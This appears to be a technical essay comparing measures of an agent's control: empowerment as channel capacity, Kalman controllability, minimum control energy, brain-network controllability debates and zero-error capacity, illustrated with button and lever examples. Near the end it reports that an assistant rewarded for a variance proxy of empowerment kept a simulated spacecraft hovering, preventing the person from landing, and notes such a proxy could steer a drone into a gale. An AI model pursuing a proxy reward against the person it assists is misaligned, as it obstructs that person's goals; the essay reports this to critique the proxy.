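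Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, show that empowerment, the most information that the agent's choice can convey through its later state, already contains a comparison of this kind. They replace the choice of a single action with the choice of a skill, which is a whole policy that can react to events. The agent picks a skill at the start state, follows it until a random stopping time set by the discount factor, and ends in some state. It then goes back to the start and does the same again. Let *H* be the number of such attempts until one ends in a given state. Their Lemma 4.2 is

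$$\text{empowerment}(s_0) = \max \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}[H(s_0 \to s_+)] - \log \mathbb{E}[H(s_0 \to s_+ \mid z)]\Big]$$

The first term is for an agent that picks a skill at random for each attempt, and the second is for an agent that uses the same skill *z* every time. The outer average is over skills and the states *s*₊ they lead to, and the maximum is over sets of skills.

If each attempt is one press, the agent with four sure buttons needs four attempts on average to get A by pressing at random and one by always pressing button 1, which saves log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits. With the random draw, it needs four attempts on average either way and saves nothing. The passenger also saves nothing, because she has only one skill. With the noisy buttons, always pressing button 1 cuts the average wait for A from 4 attempts to 1.11, but raises the wait for each of the other outcomes to 30. Those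 outcomes count as negative savings when they come up by accident, so the average saving is 1.37 bits.

If an attempt ends in a state with probability *q*, it takes 1/*q* attempts on average to get there. The difference between the two logarithms is then the logarithm of how much more likely the state becomes when the agent commits to the skill. The average of that quantity is, by definition, the information conveyed. This proves the lemma exactly, but the lemma only restates empowerment.

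The lemma's conditions also limit how well "time" describes what it measures. The process must have discrete states. All attempts are independent and begin at the same start state, so the robot loses only one attempt if it falls down the stairs. *H* is the number of attempts, regardless of how many steps each takes, and an attempt succeeds only if it ends in the target state, even if it passed through that state earlier. The saving is a ratio, so going from 1,000 attempts to 500 counts as much as going from 2 to 1.

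Ji and colleagues present the lemma as showing that empowerment is high at bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, where the agent has to commit to one side or the other to get anywhere quickly. Bottlenecks don't appear in the formula, and the evidence for this interpretation comes from small grids. When the opening between two halves of a grid was in a corner, empowerment was highest in the middle of each half at γ = 0.5 and at the opening at γ = 0.95.

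In a variant in their appendix, the agent follows one skill until it ends, then picks another at random wherever it happens to be. Traps have lasting effects because the agent is never reset to the start. Ji and colleagues measure the distance to a state as −log E[β^*H*], where *H* now counts the skills used before the agent first arrives and β is a second discount factor. Apart from the logarithm, this is discounted reachability for a given way of behaving, counted in skills instead of steps. The information that the first skill gives about the later state then equals the average amount by which knowing that skill reduces this distance. This quantity differs from ordinary empowerment, although the two gave similar maps on the grids.

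## Weighing outcomes by the effort it takes to reach them

An agent can often reach a state sooner by pushing harder, so time is only one measure of how hard a state is to reach. Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, encountered the problem of unreliable reachability as a question of effort. Their agent is a controller whose inputs, such as the force of a motor, can be any number, and its states are also numbers, such as positions and speeds. The field's basic test shows whether the controller can reach every state, but not how hard it would have to push.

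### Kalman's rank test

The test applies to linear models, in which

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)$$

Here *x(t)* is a list of *n* numbers describing the state at time *t*, and *u(t)* is the input the controller chooses. The matrix *A* determines how the state changes without input, and *B* determines how the input affects the state. The model has no randomness, so the controller can reliably reach any state it can possibly reach.

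Suppose a motor drives a trolley along a frictionless track. The state is the trolley's position and speed, and in each step the speed adds to the position and the push adds to the speed:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A push changes the speed at once, which is the direction *B*, or (0, 1). A step later it has also changed the position, which gives the direction *AB*, or (1, 1). The controller can reach every state if such directions together span all *n* dimensions. *The missing role of gray matter in studying brain controllability* states this as Rudolf Kalman's condition that the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has full rank. The trolley meets this condition because (0, 1) and (1, 1) point in different directions, so the motor can bring it to any position at any speed in two steps.

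If the motor wears out until each push has a thousandth of its former effect, the two directions shrink to (0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.001). They still differ, so the trolley passes, and it would fail only if the motor had no effect.

### The cheapest way to reach a state

Control theorists usually measure effort by the sum of the squared inputs, which they call energy. If the state starts at zero, then after *T* steps it is

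$$x(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{T-1-t} B\, u(t) = C\mathbf{u}$$

where **u** is the whole list of inputs and the columns of *C* are the directions *B*, *AB* and so on. Many lists of inputs may lead to the same target *x*_f. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, give the cheapest one, which is

$$\mathbf{u}^* = C^\top W^{-1} x_f, \qquad W = CC^\top = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} A^{\tau} B B^\top (A^\top)^{\tau}$$

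The symbol ⊤ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. *W* is the controllability Gramian, which adds up the effects the inputs can have on the state within *T* steps.

To see why **u*** is cheapest, take any other list that reaches the target. It differs from **u*** by some list **v** that has no effect on the final state, so *C***v** = 0. Then **u***·**v** = *x*_f⊤*W*⁻¹*C***v** = 0, which means that the other list's energy is the energy of **u*** plus the energy of **v**. The lowest possible energy is therefore

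$$E_{\min} = x_f^\top W^{-1} x_f$$

With its original motor and two steps, the trolley uses 2 units of effort to stop at position 1, one to start and one to brake. Passing through position 1 at speed 1 takes only 1 unit, because the motor doesn't have to brake. With the worn motor, both outcomes take a million times as much effort.

Each eigenvalue λ of *W* corresponds to a particular direction, and moving the system one unit in that direction takes an effort of 1/λ. The hardest direction therefore takes 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. If λ_min is zero, the system fails Kalman's test, as *A practical guide to methodological considerations* (2019) explains for brain networks. If λ_min is very small but not zero, the system passes the test, even though moving it in the hardest direction takes a great deal of effort.

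Suppose the state is a single number that changes only when the controller acts, and each input moves it by 0.001 times the input. Then *W* is *T* × 0.001², and moving the state one unit in *T* steps takes an effort of 1,000,000 / *T*. Moving it in one step requires an input of 1,000, for an effort of 1,000,000. Over 100 steps, the controller can use an input of 10 each time, for a total effort of 10,000.

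More time doesn't always help this much. If the state loses a tenth of its value at every step, the effect of early inputs fades, so *W* never exceeds 0.001² / 0.19 and the effort required never falls below 190,000 units, however long the controller takes.

### Networks driven from a few points

In a network, a state that is possible to reach can take an enormous amount of energy to reach, because the controller acts on only a few nodes and relies on the links to carry its influence to the rest. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo describe a line of *n* nodes in which each node passes half its value to the next and the controller acts only on the first. The network passes Kalman's test at any length, but the smallest eigenvalue of its controllability Gramian is 2^(−2*n*+2). With 20 nodes, putting one unit into the last node takes an input of 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, which uses 275 billion units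 of energy.

They also prove a general limit for networks whose links are symmetric and whose activity dies out by itself. If the controller acts on *m* of the *n* nodes, and μ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of *A*, then

$$\lambda_{\min}(W) \le \frac{\mu^{2(\lceil n/m \rceil - 1)}}{1 - \mu^2}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With μ = 0.9 and 100 nodes, a controller that acts on one node needs at least 220 million units to reach the hardest state. With ten nodes, the lower limit drops to 1.3 units. If the controller always acts on the same number of nodes, the energy it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, and to keep the energy below a fixed limit, it has to act on a number of nodes that grows in proportion to *n*.

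### Can one region control the brain?

Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015), in *Controllability of structural brain networks*, asked whether input to a single region could steer the whole brain. They scanned eight healthy adults three times each, divided each brain into 234 regions, and estimated the strength of the nerve-fibre connections between every pair. From these strengths they built the matrix *A* of a linear model without noise. The smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian was above zero for every region, and they concluded that the brain is "theoretically controllable" from any one of them.

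The smallest eigenvalues averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³. An eigenvalue that small implies that the hardest state takes 4 × 10²² units of effort to reach, and Gu and colleagues described control from one region as extremely hard in practice. They also found that the values varied between scans, although their order of magnitude was consistent. The largest eigenvalues were always at least 1, and standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computed value of 10⁻²³ could easily be rounding error.

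Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, repeated the analysis on four public datasets with 66 to 264 regions each. They could not invert the Gramian for any single region, so the calculation gave no evidence of control from one region. By their count, a controller would have to act on 16% to 28% of the regions, whether it started with the best-connected, the worst-connected or randomly chosen ones.

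In their reply, *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett (2019) agreed that numerical tests are unreliable here, and relied instead on a proof. The proof, from *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks* by Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017), shows that if a path starting at the controlled region visits every other region exactly once, the network passes Kalman's test for almost every choice of connection strengths. All the networks in their data had such a path from every region.

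The exceptions to "almost every" are a few exact coincidences. In Menara and colleagues' example of three linked regions, the controller acts on region 1. It can't fully control the network if the links from region 1 to regions 2 and 3 are exactly equal, because it then can't affect those two regions differently. Even a slight difference between the links restores control.

But a network close to such a coincidence passes the test and still takes a lot of energy to control. Suppose the links from region 1 have strengths 0.51 and 0.50, and the link between regions 2 and 3 has strength 0.50. To raise region 2 by one unit and lower region 3 by one, leaving region 1 at zero, the controller needs inputs of −200, 100 and 102 in three steps, or about 60,000 units of energy. If the first link has strength 0.60 instead, the same change takes about 650 units. The proof therefore shows that the model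 passes the rank test, but not how much energy it takes to control.

Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett also objected that the critics' count of regions depends on an arbitrary limit on energy. This is true, and a probability cut-off has the same weakness. But the count may not change much with the limit. In a network of 1,000 nodes with μ = 0.9, the bound above requires a controller with 1,000 units of energy to act on at least about 24 nodes, and one with a million units to act on at least about 13. *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* found that, in a different kind of brain network, the energies were exceedingly high unless the controller acted on 15% to 20% of the nodes, which is similar to the figure from Tu and colleagues.

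Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Brain controllability*, answered that "only practical controllability matters". They added that the linear model at best approximates the brain near its resting state. This limit is a serious objection even to the theoretical claim. The eigenvalue that Gu and colleagues reported implies that the hardest state to reach requires inputs about 2 × 10¹¹ times as large as the change they produce. There is no reason to expect the model to be accurate at that scale, so a proof about the model doesn't show that a real brain could reach the state even with unlimited energy.

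The two groups also disagreed about whether graded measures reveal anything special about the brain. Gu and colleagues had found that a region's average controllability, which measures how far it can shift the brain's state on average with little energy, correlated at 0.91 with the total strength of its connections. Tu and colleagues found the same relationship after randomly rewiring the networks. Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett then showed that brain networks differ from several kinds of random network, and Suweis and colleagues showed that such differences appear or vanish depending on how researchers assign connection strengths.

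Later work has partly changed the question. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* (2023; journal version 2025) targets only a few broad activity patterns, instead of every combination of activity in 214 regions. With fewer patterns, the smallest eigenvalue was above zero for every region, whereas the standard calculation failed. Some clinical researchers still treat the original result as settled. For example, *Brain Network Controllability and Its Regional Gene Expression Profile*, a late-2025 study of patients with major depression, refers to "the established controllability of the brain structure".

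### A limited budget in a noisy world

Measuring only the energy needed to reach an outcome leaves out chance. If the controller has limited energy and a random disturbance adds to the final state, the result is a Gaussian channel, a standard model of communication in which the outcome is a multiple of the input plus bell-shaped noise. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses this model to calculate empowerment, which is the channel's capacity.

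When the state is a single number, *b* is the effect of one unit of input, *P* is the average energy the controller may spend, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the capacity in bits is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{b^2 P}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With *b* = 0.001, *P* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.0001 and the capacity is about 0.00007 bits. One unit of energy lets the controller move the state by at most 0.001, while the noise typically moves it a hundred times as far. The controller can raise the chance of a positive final state only from 50% to 50.4%.

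The table shows how the three measures change as the input weakens, with the same budget and noise.

| Effect of one unit of input | Can reach every state | Energy to move one unit in one step | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | yes | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | yes | 10,000 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | yes | 1,000,000 | 0.00007 |
| 0 | no | impossible | 0 |

The capacity formula needs both the energy budget and the noise. With unlimited energy, the controller could always push hard enough to overcome the disturbance. Without noise, even a tiny movement would count as a distinct outcome. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, note that in the noiseless case empowerment always takes its maximum value if different actions have different results. They therefore add a little artificial noise to deterministic simulations, so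 the score depends partly on how much they add.

More time helps less than one would expect from the energy figures. If the controller spreads one unit of energy over 100 steps and the disturbance occurs only at the end, capacity rises to 0.007 bits. If a disturbance of the same size occurs at every step, the extra noise cancels the gain and capacity stays at 0.00007 bits. Both capacities assume inputs fixed in advance, as in the minimum-energy formula. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo acknowledge that a real network would need feedback to correct for noise.

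For a state with several dimensions and equal noise in each, the eigenvalues of the Gramian replace *b*², and the controller divides its budget among the directions. Suppose one direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and another has 2.5 × 10⁻²³, as small as in the brain networks. With the same budget and noise, the controller should put everything into the first direction, and the capacity is 3.33 bits, the same as without the second. The rank test counts both directions equally, and the worst-case energy depends almost entirely on the second. Capacity is the better guide to what this controller can do because a nearly useless direction has almost no effect on it.

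### Whose effort, and in which units

Weighing outcomes by the energy they take distinguishes a strong motor from a worn one, but it doesn't distinguish the five test cases. If every press uses one unit of energy, the least energy that can produce any outcome is one unit in every case, including the random draw. Averaging the energy used over repeated attempts does distinguish the cases, but this again measures waiting rather than effort. Measuring energy adds something new only when the agent can push harder instead of waiting longer.

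The result depends on how effort is measured. Squaring the inputs counts one large push as more effort than several small pushes that add up to the same total, and this is the only reason that spreading the movement over 100 steps took a hundredth of the effort. If effort were proportional to the size of each push, the total would be 1,000 units either way. Squaring may suit an electric motor, where heat losses grow with the square of the current, but it has no obvious justification when the input is money or political effort.

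The worst-case energy also depends on the units of the state. If the engineer records the trolley's position in kilometres instead of metres, the energy needed to move one unit in the hardest direction rises from 2.6 to about 2 million, although the trolley and its motor are the same. The result of Kalman's test stays the same because rescaling the state doesn't change the rank, and the channel capacity stays the same because the noise is rescaled along with the movement.

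The same price can also be a greater burden for one agent than for another. A £100 ticket takes a larger share of a student's money than of a millionaire's. If the measure uses prices, both have the same power to travel, but if it uses the share of each person's money, the millionaire has more. The second measure seems closer to what people mean by power, but it has to include the agent's resources.

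How much extra effort a more reliable route is worth depends on how much the agent values the outcome. Suppose one route to an outcome takes 10 units of effort and always works, while another takes 1 unit and works nine times in ten. An agent with only 5 units available can take only the second. An agent that can take either should choose the second if reaching the outcome is worth less than 90 units of effort to it, and the first if it is worth more. Anyone who ranks the two routes without knowing the agent's goals has to assume a value for the outcome.

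## Channel capacity as a measure of control

Channel capacity measures how much the outcome can reveal about which action the agent took. It can be calculated without deciding how much to penalize effort, setting a probability cut-off or guessing what the agent values. For example, an agent might press one of several buttons while a friend sees only the outcome. If the friend can always name the button, each button has its own effect and the agent controls what happens. If the outcome gives the friend no clue, it makes no difference which button the agent presses.

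Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed this measure in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* and called it empowerment. They first considered counting an agent's possible actions, much as Othello players compare how many moves each side has. This count is a poor guide to influence because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions.

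### Actions as messages

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's action *A* as a message and the later outcome *S* as the signal that arrives. The information that the outcome carries about the action is the mutual information:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

*H(S|A)* is the spread and *H(A|S)* is the overlap. The uncertainty about the outcome minus the spread always equals the uncertainty about the action minus the overlap.

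Mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each action. An agent that has the four sure buttons but always presses button 1 conveys nothing, because the friend already knows what it will press. Yet it could have had B, C or D. Empowerment is therefore the highest mutual information that any mix of actions can give, which is the channel capacity:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

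Channel capacity measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) calls this quantity potential empowerment and uses a separate measure, effective empowerment, for the influence of a particular set of policies. In the original definition, *S* is what the agent's sensors register. In the test cases the agent sees the outcome, so *S* is the outcome itself.

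The probabilities must describe what happens when the agent sets its action freely. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. Her umbrella is then good evidence about the weather, but she has no power over the weather, which would be the same if she left the umbrella at home. Salge and colleagues therefore require that nothing else causes both the action and the outcome, and that the outcome does not influence the action.

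### Why it reduces to counting without chance

If each action has one fixed result, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. The mutual information then equals *H(S)*, the uncertainty about the outcome before the action is known. With *N* reachable outcomes, *H(S)* is at most log₂ *N*, and it reaches that value only when all of them are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action for each outcome and using those actions equally often, so its empowerment is log₂ *N*.

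Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 100 squares, in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still. Over five moves, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined squares, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the best connected, where it can reach 46.

When actions have no random effects, empowerment has the same weaknesses as counting reachable outcomes. Given 100 moves, the agent can reach any of the 100 squares from any other, so every square scores log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, and the scores no longer show which positions are better. If the agent's sensors also record its past moves, it gets credit for every possible sequence of moves, as the prisoner with two useless buttons did.

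### Finding the best mix of actions

When outcomes depend on chance, the mix of actions that achieves channel capacity is often not obvious. In 1972, Blahut and Arimoto each published a method for finding it, which Salge and colleagues use to calculate empowerment.

1. Give every action some probability, for example an equal one.
2. Work out how often each outcome comes up under this mix, *p(s)*.
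3. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes differ from those of the mix:

$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power *d(a)*, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of *d(a)*, weighted by the actions' probabilities, stops rising. This average is the estimate of the capacity.

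Suppose button 1 always gives A, button 2 always gives B, and button 3 gives A or B with equal probability. The computer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each button, so A and B come up equally often. Button 1 gives A twice as often as the mix does, so its *d* is 1 bit, and so is button 2's. Button 3 gives exactly what the mix gives, so its *d* is 0. Step 4 doubles the first two probabilities and leaves the third unchanged, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after rescaling. In successive rounds, the estimate rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94. It approaches 1 bit as the probability of button 3 shrinks towards zero.

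Button 3 adds no capacity because the agent can produce the same mixture by choosing at random between the other two. In the geometric description given by Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, an agent that maximises empowerment uses only policies at the extremes of the range of possible effects, and none whose effects are a mixture of other policies' effects.

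Every action must start with a probability above zero, because the method updates probabilities by multiplying them and so can never raise one from zero. From any such start, the method finds the true maximum. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the problem is concave, so there are no lower peaks where the computer could get stuck. The capacity always lies between the current estimate and the largest *d*, so the computer can stop once these two are close.

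The computation grows quickly with the number of moves, because the method calculates a *d* for every sequence of moves. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly ten million sequences of ten.

### The capacity of the five cases

In the test cases, an agent reaches the channel capacity by using its buttons equally often. With four outcomes, the uncertainty about the outcome cannot exceed 2 bits, and within each case every button has the same spread, so the capacity is at most 2 bits minus the spread. Using the buttons equally often makes all four outcomes equally likely, which reaches this limit.

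| Case | Spread (bits) | Capacity (bits) | Sure outcomes with the same capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Random draw | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy buttons | 0.63 | 1.37 | 2.6 |
| Two coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Overlapping buttons | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is 2 raised to the power of the capacity. By this measure, an agent that gets its chosen outcome nine times in ten has about as much control as one that chooses among 2.6 guaranteed outcomes.

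The random draw scores 0, and would still score 0 with a million balls in the tub. Kenny's examples of luck suggested that a measure of power should give this result, and that the score should fall gradually as control gets worse. Capacity also falls gradually: the noisy buttons would score 2 bits if they never failed, 1.90 with an error rate of 1%, 1.37 with 10%, 0.79 with 25%, and 0.21 with 50%. The drop is steep at first, then slows, and capacity reaches zero at 75%, where every button gives the four outcomes equally often and the agent has no more control than Bob. The raw count of outcomes stays at four whatever the error rate.

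Above a 75% failure rate, the capacity rises again. If each button never gives its own outcome and gives the other three equally often, the agent can't choose what it gets but can rule out any one outcome, so the capacity is 0.42 bits.

Capacity also agrees with the ordering by imitation. If one agent can imitate another by choosing at random among its own buttons, it can send any message the other could send, so its capacity is at least as high.

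### Overlap lowers capacity, but spread alone does not

An agent that chooses between two certain outcomes has a channel capacity of 1 bit, and so does an agent that chooses between two coin tosses with no outcomes in common. The tosses add one bit to the overall uncertainty about the outcome, but also one bit to the uncertainty that remains once the agent's choice is known. Capacity is calculated by subtracting the second from the first, so the added bits cancel.

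To see how much the overlap matters, suppose button 1 always gives A and button 2 gives B or C with probability 0.5 each. The friend can always tell which button the agent pressed, so the capacity is 1 bit. Now change button 2 so that it gives A or B with probability 0.5 each. The spread is the same as before, and so are the best attainment probabilities of A and B, which are 1 and 0.5. But the friend can't tell which button produced an A, and the capacity falls to 0.32 bits.

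Overlap between buttons lowers channel capacity only when the agent can't avoid it, so adding a fifth sure button that also gives A doesn't change it. With the overlapping buttons, the agent gets 1 bit by using only buttons 1 and 3, and buttons 2 and 4 add nothing. The overlapping buttons therefore have the same capacity as the two coin tosses, even though they guarantee four pairs of outcomes and the coin tosses guarantee only two.

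Bastankhah and colleagues prove a general version of the indifference to spread. They consider worlds in which part of the state changes at random, is unaffected by the agent, and does not affect anything the agent controls. This part adds nothing to the mutual information, because it carries no information about the agent's policy. The agent also gains nothing by reacting to it. They tested this in three simulated environments by adding uncontrollable random numbers to the observations of an agent trained with a method that approximates empowerment. The agent's learned description of its surroundings varied about a thousand times more with the features that mattered for control than with the random ones.

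Random differences between outcomes don't add to channel capacity, which is an advantage when those differences don't matter. For example, listing the kitchen's four corners as separate outcomes can remove the kitchen from a threshold count, but it doesn't change the capacity.

Channel capacity does not measure whether an agent can get a particular outcome, which is a drawback when particular outcomes matter. Suppose Bob gets a second lever, so that one lever gives him a random odd-numbered ball and the other a random even-numbered one. His capacity is 1 bit, the same as that of someone who can choose either ball 7 or ball 8. If both want ball 7, Bob has a 1 in 500,000 chance of getting it, while the other person is certain to get it.

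Informative failures can even raise the score. Suppose each of four buttons delivers its own prize one time in a hundred and otherwise lights a lamp of its own colour. The friend can always tell which button the agent pressed, so the capacity is 2 bits, as high as with four sure prizes. The agent does control which lamp can light. But if we describe the outcome only as a particular prize or no prize, the capacity falls to 0.02 bits. The capacity therefore depends on which differences between outcomes we include, as the result did when we counted states or sets of histories.

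### Many presses or one

Capacity comes from the study of communication, where a sender uses the same channel repeatedly. Shannon (1956), in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel*, defines it using codes, which are lists of signal sequences that stand for messages. Capacity is the highest rate of information per signal that codes can approach while the probability of error approaches zero as the sequences get longer.

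The simplest way to reduce errors with the noisy buttons is repetition. If the agent presses the same button three times and the friend goes by the majority, errors fall from 10% to about 2%. But the agent then conveys 2 bits in three presses, or 0.67 bits per press. Shannon's result implies that better codes can bring errors as close to zero as the agent likes while conveying almost 1.37 bits per press, if the sequences of presses are long enough.

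An agent that presses once can't use such codes. It can pick any of the four outcomes and get it with probability 0.9. If it uses only two of the buttons, the friend still names the wrong one about 7% of the time. One press therefore gives the agent nothing equivalent to a choice among 2.6 sure outcomes.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose Ann may choose any of the million balls, but the machine jams 19 times in 20 and gives her nothing. One time in 20 the outcome conveys about 20 bits, and otherwise it conveys none, so her capacity is about 1 bit, the same as that of someone who chooses between two sure outcomes. Ann is far better off than that person if she can try all afternoon, but if she has only one try, she has a 95% chance of getting nothing.

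For a single press, capacity is meaningful only as an average. When a noisy button works, the friend gains 1.85 bits, and when it fails, the outcome misleads the friend by 2.91 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 1.37 bits, as the savings in waiting time did. This average doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. For example, a choice between two sure outcomes, the two coin tosses, the overlapping buttons, Ann's jamming machine and a set of four noisy buttons that fail 19% of the time all have a capacity of about 1 bit.

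The best formal case for using empowerment as a stand-in for success also concerns the long run. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a person's empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the average reward they achieve. The horizon must be long, the person's behaviours must cover the possible states evenly, and the person must be able to reach every state given unlimited time. The last assumption rules out permanent traps, so the theorem doesn't support using empowerment for a decision that the agent can make only once.

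### Zero errors, or a few

Shannon also studied zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which a sender can convey information with no chance of error. He called two signals adjacent if some output can result from either of them. If every pair of signals is adjacent, any two signal sequences of the same length can produce the same output sequence, so no code with more than one message is free of error and the zero-error capacity is 0. Otherwise, it is above 0.

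Any of the noisy buttons can give any outcome, so their zero-error capacity is 0. It would be 0 even if each button failed only once in a million presses. Zero-error capacity has the same flaw as accounts of ability that require a guarantee. The two coin tosses have no outcome in common, so they score 1 bit. The overlapping buttons also score 1 bit, because buttons 1 and 3 have no outcome in common and the zero-error capacity can't exceed the ordinary capacity of 1 bit.

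Zero-error capacity and the raw count both depend only on which outcomes each button can produce, so an engineer can use either without knowing the probabilities. Of the two, only zero-error capacity gives the random draw its lowest score.

Zero-error capacity measures how many bits per use an agent can convey over repeated uses with no chance of error. Suppose the agent presses one of five buttons in a circle, numbered 0 to 4, and a friend who sees only the outcome tries to tell which button it was. Each button gives either its own outcome or that of the next button round. In one press, the agent can use at most two buttons that the friend never confuses, such as 0 and 2, and so conveys 1 bit. Using only those two buttons gives four safe messages in two presses, but Shannon found a set of five: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. The agent can therefore convey at least 1.16 bits per press without error.

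For a one-off act, a more suitable measure allows only one press and a small rate of error. We choose a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and find the largest number of buttons that the agent could use equally often while the friend still names the right one at least 90% of the time. The score is the logarithm of that number.

| Case | Capacity | Zero-error capacity | One press, up to 10% errors | One press, up to 5% errors |
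|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random draw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy buttons | 1.37 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlapping buttons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ann's jamming machine scores 0 at either tolerance, which is right for someone with a single try. But the one-press score jumps when the error rate crosses the tolerance, much as a threshold count jumps at its cut-off. With a 10% tolerance, the jump is smaller than the threshold count's, because the number of usable buttons falls only from four to three when wear lowers the noisy buttons' reliability from 0.90 to 0.89. Like capacity, the one-press score doesn't depend on spread, so Bob's two levers still score 1 bit.

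### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Outcomes such as positions and speeds can take any value on a continuous scale. Salge and colleagues point out that without noise, an agent could encode a message of any length in the decimal places of a single movement, so its capacity would be infinite. In a noiseless computer simulation, nearly every state gets the maximum score, so Jung and colleagues added artificial noise to theirs.

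Noise keeps the capacity finite if the agent's energy is also limited, as in the channel that control engineers use. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that heat and imperfect sensors always limit how finely a physical agent can distinguish outcomes. It suggests making this limit explicit by dividing the outcomes into cells of a fixed size.

The edges of such cells can create apparent differences in control that don't exist in the world. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, while the modeller rounds each position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 the agent can step to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. From 1.0 it can step to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent therefore appears to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

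Even with noise, researchers know the exact capacity of a continuous channel only in special cases, such as linear channels with bell-shaped noise. One common estimate uses a neural network in the role of the friend. After seeing an outcome *s*, the network assigns a probability *q(a|s)* to each action *a*, and the estimate rests on the inequality

$$I(A;S) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a)}\right]$$

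The two sides are equal when the network's probabilities are exactly right. Less accurate probabilities give a lower value, so in principle this method can underestimate the agent's control but not overestimate it. Zhao and colleagues found that such estimates are often unstable in training. In their experiments, they matched the true pattern of empowerment in simple systems but not in more complicated ones.

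Estimating from too few samples can produce the opposite error. Suppose Bob has four identical levers, each of which gives him a random ball from the million. If a program pulls each lever once, it will almost certainly get four different balls. If it then treats each lever as always giving the ball it gave that time, it will calculate Bob's empowerment as 2 bits, when it is really 0. Salge and colleagues warn that dividing outcomes too finely for the number of samples can greatly inflate the information estimate in this way.

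### Proxies that mistake noise for control

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) interprets empowerment as the largest volume of final states the agent can achieve, or in effect the number of options open to it. This interpretation works when the noise is the same everywhere, but it makes it easy to overlook the second term of *H(S) − H(S|A)*. *H(S)* measures how varied the outcomes are, and subtracting *H(S|A)* removes the variety that the agent didn't choose, so an estimator that keeps only *H(S)* rewards noise.

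Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used such an estimator for machines that help people without knowing their goals. Their assistant receives an extra reward when the person's empowerment is high. Proper estimates were too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it, so they used a proxy, the variance of the final states across several simulated runs of random actions from the current state.

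If we number the outcomes A to D from 1 to 4, this variance is 1.25 in all five test cases, because pressing buttons at random produces the four outcomes equally often in every case. Like the raw count, the proxy therefore does not distinguish four reliable buttons from a random draw.

When noise differs from place to place, ranking places by variance can give the opposite order to ranking them by capacity. Suppose that in calm air a drone's commands typically shift its final position by 1 metre and the air adds random movements of about 0.1 metres. The variance of its final position is 1.01 and the capacity is 3.33 bits. In a gale, the commands typically shift it by only 0.1 metres and the gusts by 2 metres, so the variance is 4.01 and the capacity is 0.002 bits. An assistant that maximised variance as a proxy for capacity would steer the drone into the gale.

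Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise that is the same in every state and weak compared with the effects of actions. Under these conditions the second term is nearly constant, so leaving it out hardly changes the ranking of states. In their main experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an assistant. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary assistant and 33% of the time with one trained on the proxy. The proxy can therefore be useful, but the experiment didn't test it in conditions where some states were much noisier than others. When the reward for empowerment was too large, the assistant also tended to keep the craft hovering, which prevented the person from landing.

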